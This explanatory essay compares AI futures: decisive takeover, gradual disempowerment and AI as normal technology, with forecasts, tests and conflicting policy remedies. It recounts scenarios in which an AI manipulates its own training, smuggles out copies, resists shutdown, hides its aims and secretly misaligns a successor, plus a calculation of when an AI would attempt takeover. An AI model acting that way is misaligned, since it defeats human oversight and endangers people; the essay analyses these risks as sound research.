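The scenarios that begin with imperfect AI have three main alternatives. In a decisive takeover, a superintelligence seizes control. In gradual disempowerment, people lose their influence without anyone seizing it. The third view is that AI is a "normal" technology, whose effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations adapt.

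### Decisive takeover

The argument for expecting a decisive AI takeover starts from two claims about goals, which Kasirzadeh summarises. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AI could combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, because these steps help achieve almost any goal. An AI with a harmless-sounding goal might therefore take resources people need to live and remove anyone able to switch it off.

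Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, state this view most starkly in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't choose exactly what an AI will want, because they grow it through training instead of designing it part by part. A slightly wrong preference may do little harm in a weak system but would be fatal in a superintelligence. Developers would also get only one chance, because nobody could correct the system after it had taken control. On this view, years of improving behaviour in weaker models are little evidence that a superintelligence would be safe.

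*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* retells a story about an AI called Sable that wants to escape and take over. Sable manipulates its own training to reinforce that desire, then smuggles out copies of itself. It creates a virus, and people desperate for a cure give it computing power and access to the physical world. It uses these to become more intelligent, and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable.

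In AI 2027, a scenario that a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, AI takes over through smaller steps. Each AI helps build and align the next, until the badly misaligned Agent 4 secretly makes Agent 5 even more misaligned. Barak finds this much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden leap and is set in plausible companies and security agencies. But he thinks the scenario has become less likely, since today's models do not seem to scheme.

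Kokotajlo's group has revised its dates several times. An early revision moved its date for AI that codes autonomously from 2027 to the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" later moved closer, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

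The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), puts real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group also lists missed predictions: China has not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey measure of how much AI matters to the public has not risen as predicted.

The same update includes a simple way to estimate the date. It takes the speed-up that AI gives to programmers, subtracts 1, and assumes that the result doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the Automated Coder requires a 20-fold speed-up, and that doubling takes five months. The result has to grow from 1 to 19, which would take about 21 months.

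The answer depends heavily on the starting speed-up from AI, which is hard to measure. Anthropic staff surveyed reported an average speed-up of four times, which would cut the wait to about 13 months. The highest figure from a METR study, 1.2 times, would lengthen it to about 33 months. METR thought its study probably understated the benefit, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. All the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

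### Gradual disempowerment

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* is a forerunner of this account and the source of the slow-rolling catastrophe scenario that Ngo discussed. Christiano worried that AI would make people much better at pursuing what they can measure. A police force might use it to reduce the number of reported crimes, which is easier than reducing crime. Bales adds that a researcher who wants more citations could publish papers with errors, because other researchers would cite them in their corrections.

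The computer scientist Andrew Critch described another forerunner, the "production web". In this scenario, companies automate their management and increasingly trade with one another, because automated partners are faster. Each company is profitable and breaks few rules. Together they form an economy that nobody understands well enough to stop, and they use up things people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

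*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops this idea most fully. It argues that economies and governments have served ordinary people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and much of people's influence may disappear with it. Laws and elections might remain, but governments would have less reason to heed them.

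Competition alone can cause this, even if no AI misbehaves and no person wants it. The same is true of the systemic loss of control that Bales counts among the possible results of a polycrisis. Unlike most scenarios that begin with imperfect AI, this outcome could follow from AI that works very well.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the third view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and they object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

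In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate their argument that AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, not when a company develops it. A company must first develop an ability and turn it into a product. Users then have to learn the product, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to intervene.

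Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's power are external, and would therefore remain even if AI began to improve itself. For example, people would still have to pass laws and reorganise hospitals, however good the algorithms became. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that developers can keep AI under control without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't look particularly hard.

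*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow it down. Many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics take only the power seriously. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them from AI. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and they want to reform institutions as well as rely on them.

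Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Suppose that finding a drug takes two years and testing it takes eight. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total only from ten years to eight. Some people conclude from such limits that AI will change little, but Kapoor and colleagues go on to ask how regulators could make testing faster.

### The accounts side by side

| | Early harms from imperfect AI | Decisive takeover | Gradual disempowerment | Normal technology |
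|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Useful but flawed AI | Superintelligence, or AI able to build it | AI that is better or cheaper than people at most important work | Today's AI and its successors |
| Cause | Errors, misuse and unequal gains wear society down | An AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend | Competition rewards those who hand decisions to AI | People misuse AI or adapt to it badly |
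| Speed | Years, perhaps ending in a sudden collapse | Possibly very fast once AI automates AI research | Years or decades | Gradual for the economy, faster for misuse |
| Warning | Many failures, but no clear measure of the total | Perhaps none, if the AI hides its aims | Plenty, but each step looks reasonable | Plenty, because harm appears in use |
| Reversibility | Possible until too little resilience is left | None after the takeover | Harder as people lose skills and influence | Usually possible |
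| Main remedy | Track and repair damage in every sector | Stop or tightly control the most advanced development | Agree on limits to what AI may decide | Build resilience and reform institutions |

Accounts of early harm don't fit well into some classifications of views on AI. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sort experts into three groups. One expects the first country or company with superintelligence to dominate the rest. Another expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence, suddenly or gradually. The third expects AI to replace much human work without causing anything like extinction. Kasirzadeh belongs to none of these groups, because she thinks an existential catastrophe could happen without superintelligence.

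### Whether flawed AI is enough

Proponents of AI 2027 and of AI as normal technology jointly wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in *Asterisk* in 2025. Kapoor and his co-authors from both sides expected that, until at least 2029, AI would still fail at routine tasks and be unsuitable for work that demands very high reliability.

These accounts disagree about what imperfect AI can lead to. A system that can't reliably book a flight might still be excellent at AI research, where developers can test many ideas quickly and discard the failures. Kokotajlo's group thinks that could be enough to start rapid progress towards superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor expect flawed systems to cause damage that institutions can mostly contain, while Kasirzadeh and Bales expect the damage to weaken the institutions themselves.

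Evidence from medicine partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors use AI, but much of this use is for mundane work such as transcribing notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to prevent widespread irresponsible use.

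These safeguards make doctors and hospitals bear more of the loss from a mistake, and the firm in the insurance example became more careful when it bore more of its own losses. The agency behind the Arkansas care algorithm faced much weaker pressure, and its errors continued until somebody sued. The normal-technology account may therefore describe medicine well and welfare agencies badly. Nobody seems to have measured how much of society resembles each.

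### Whether capability or institutions set the pace

Kokotajlo's group expects AI progress to speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, according to Asterisk. AI research faces fewer outside obstacles than drug development, because much of it happens on a company's own computers and needs no regulator's approval. But some steps take time however clever the researcher is. The group's 2026 update accounts for the time it takes to retrain a model after each improvement, which makes very fast progress less likely.

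The evidence on whether AI can do this research differs by type of work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The AI 2027 update cites an early finding that Claude Opus 5 matches expert humans at choosing promising research directions, but only on tasks whose results researchers could verify. Both findings fit this view, but neither shows whether progress on verifiable tasks would be enough to make AI much more powerful.

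The two sides also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which many people take as proof of unusually rapid adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a technology is different from using it well. Nearly a year after "thinking" models became available in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then made the choice automatic, and use of those models rose greatly. A single product change can thus remove some barriers quickly, while others, such as outdated air traffic control systems, last for decades.

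Slow adoption protects people from some harms more than others. A company has to reorganise its work before it can replace its staff, but a criminal can use a new ability as soon as it is available. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), so their argument about misuse rests on whether attackers or defenders gain more, not on slow adoption. Harm can also occur when adoption is slow in most places but careless in a few, as the welfare scandals showed.

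### Whether people see the harm in time

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to hide its intentions, so there may be nothing to see until it acts, whereas Barak expects warning signs. He points to an OpenAI model that refuted a geometry conjecture that had stood for 80 years. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so the model could clearly carry out a long plan, yet developers have seen little sign that such models use this ability to scheme. He recommends monitoring models throughout training, because a model that has just started to scheme should be bad at it and easier to catch than after it has improved.

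Narayanan and Kapoor think warning of harms comes from AI's use. They point out that experts have been much worse at predicting AI's social effects than its abilities. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction. AI has not manipulated elections on the scale many people feared, while few expected flattering chatbots to contribute to mental health crises.

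This record is a reason to doubt any detailed story of how harms will build up, including MISTER, because such stories depend on social effects. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience, which helps even when nobody predicted the harm. Accounts of early harm raise the concern that a society could use up its resilience on one surprise and lack it for the next.

Warnings also depend on somebody reporting them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds important gaps in the European duty to report serious AI incidents. It illustrates the risk of underreporting with a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Both came to light only after the Hugging Face intrusion. If nobody reports such incidents, AIs and companies that hide their failures have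 an advantage.

### Where the accounts combine

Bales argues that a takeover is easier in a society already in crisis. A simple calculation shows why the AI would need less desire for power as well as less skill. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, an AI that weighs the risks will try only when:

p × gain from success > (1 − p) × loss from failure

An attempt with a 1% chance of success is worthwhile only if the gain is more than 99 times the loss, so only an extremely ambitious AI would try. If earlier harms raise the chance to 20%, a gain of just over four times the loss is enough, so an AI that is safe in a healthy society could be dangerous in a damaged one.

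Christiano's 2019 essay combined the accounts in a similar way. He expected that an irreversible AI catastrophe would most likely come during a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. By then society would depend too heavily on AI systems to recover if many of them failed or turned against it.

Crises could also make a takeover less likely. A country with failing power grids and little money would struggle to build more capable AI, and frightened people might disconnect existing systems. Bales's argument is strongest where harm weakens governments but leaves data centres running.

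The early-harm scenarios are also compatible with much of the normal-technology account. Narayanan and Kapoor write that their economic and safety arguments overlap very little, so a reader can accept one set without the other. Someone could agree that AI will change most jobs slowly and still believe that misuse and careless adoption will do damage faster than governments can repair it.

AI 2027 and AI as normal technology are much harder to merge. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that combining parts of each can produce an inconsistent view. One cannot consistently believe both that outside bottlenecks will limit self-improving AI and that self-improvement will remove those bottlenecks. They add that if their view is wrong, it is more likely to be wholly wrong than slightly wrong.

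### Why the remedies conflict

For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh proposes central control modelled on the rules that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

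In the earlier example, the government's emergency teams could handle 100 serious incidents a month. A cybersecurity agency would see 70 incidents and an AI accident agency would see 60. Neither would think the teams were overloaded until the agencies shared their figures and added them up.

Kasirzadeh would combine central control and distributed monitoring in one system. The two work well together as long as both are limited to monitoring. They conflict when central control also restricts who may use the strongest AI, because sector regulators, hospitals and journalists need good models to find and repair damage.

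Barak describes this as a trade-off between control and distribution. The danger that terrorists will use AI to make weapons is a reason to restrict access to strong models and to information about AI research, and to limit open-weight releases. The danger that a few people will use AI to take power is a reason to do the opposite. Barak rejects both extremes but worries most about concentrated power, so he would limit restrictions to specific, measurable risks.

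Barak suggests that monitoring could replace some restrictions. A North Korean intelligence officer may well ask an American model for help with a weapons plot if he risks only a refusal, but he may not if he fears that asking will expose the plot. Monitoring requires companies to keep records of what people ask, however, and Barak regards privacy as one of the strongest protections against totalitarianism. He would let AI monitors, but no humans, read the records under strict rules.

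Narayanan and Kapoor object to broad restrictions for another reason. AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons require and which is hard to obtain. They estimate that rivals can match the best models within months. A government trying to keep strong AI out of the wrong hands would therefore need ever wider powers, such as licensing model releases and limiting what researchers may publish. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

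They would invest in resilience instead, for example by paying people to report software flaws, testing the defences of schools and hospitals, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which requires many agencies to cooperate for years. From the viewpoint of Kasirzadeh and Bales, this is the weakest part of the plan, because earlier harms may already have weakened institutions in the countries that most need resilience.

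A pause in training new models would make a takeover less likely, but it may also lead more organisations to use unreliable AI. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence, and a pause would give safety research time to catch up. Barak warns, however, that if companies stop training new models and keep selling the old ones, they may compete even harder for customers before the pause ends. They would then have a stronger reason to push today's flawed models into hospitals, banks and power grids.

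Governments could limit this side effect by restricting high-risk uses of AI during the pause, but they would then have to enforce two sets of rules. Barak adds that outsiders would find it hard to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, and that a pause could protect the leading companies from competitors. He was pleasantly surprised that a later plan from Kokotajlo's group, *AI 2040: Plan A*, combines tight control with completely open research and wide access to AI. The plan would concentrate less power than most pause proposals but would also give more people access to dangerous knowledge.

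Racing ahead creates a similar conflict between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers: a rival overtakes, a war breaks out, or humanity loses control of AI. A government that speeds up to avoid being overtaken makes the other two dangers worse, because its rival may fear a sudden loss of power and strike first, and its own companies may cut safety work to save time. Rendall and colleagues think China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so an American sprint could provoke it into racing.

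### What each account predicts

Another record score or embarrassing failure would do little to settle the debate, because both camps signed an article that predicted both. In it, Kapoor and his co-authors expected existing benchmarks to reach their limits by 2028 while AI kept failing at routine tasks. A useful test needs to examine something on which the accounts differ.

Kokotajlo's group predicts that the Automated Coder will probably arrive within a few years and that AI progress will then speed up sharply. One of its forecasters puts the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 60%. Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. Both predictions could come true, because a company might value AI more than its engineers and still keep the engineers if the two produce more together. The pace of AI progress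 after an Automated Coder arrives is a better test. If it barely quickens for two or three years, AI 2027 will look much less plausible.

Narayanan and Kapoor more boldly predict that AI will not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that enormous amounts of computation give little advantage in forecasting, unlike in chess. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, doubts that people are close to the limits of these abilities. It points out that in many fields, a genius thought to mark the peak of human ability was later surpassed. If AI gained a clear and lasting lead in forecasting, that would be evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it would not show that AI could take over.

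Yudkowsky and Soares make few predictions that the next few years could test, because they are far more confident about the outcome than about the path to it. If models behave well until 2030, Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that those models were too weak to do otherwise. Their account is therefore hard to refute before the danger would arrive, which is a reason to judge it mainly on its arguments about training and goals.

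If gradual disempowerment is under way, people should lose influence even where AI works well. Governments might collect less of their revenue from wages and give less attention to wage earners. Companies might also lose the ability to reverse decisions they had given to AI, even though those decisions looked good on every measure they tracked.

The early-harm account predicts that, even if AI progress stopped, organisations and countries that had suffered one serious AI harm would cope worse with the next than similar ones that had not. If they consistently coped better, the case for accumulation would be much weaker, and Narayanan and Kapoor's trust in adaptation would seem justified.
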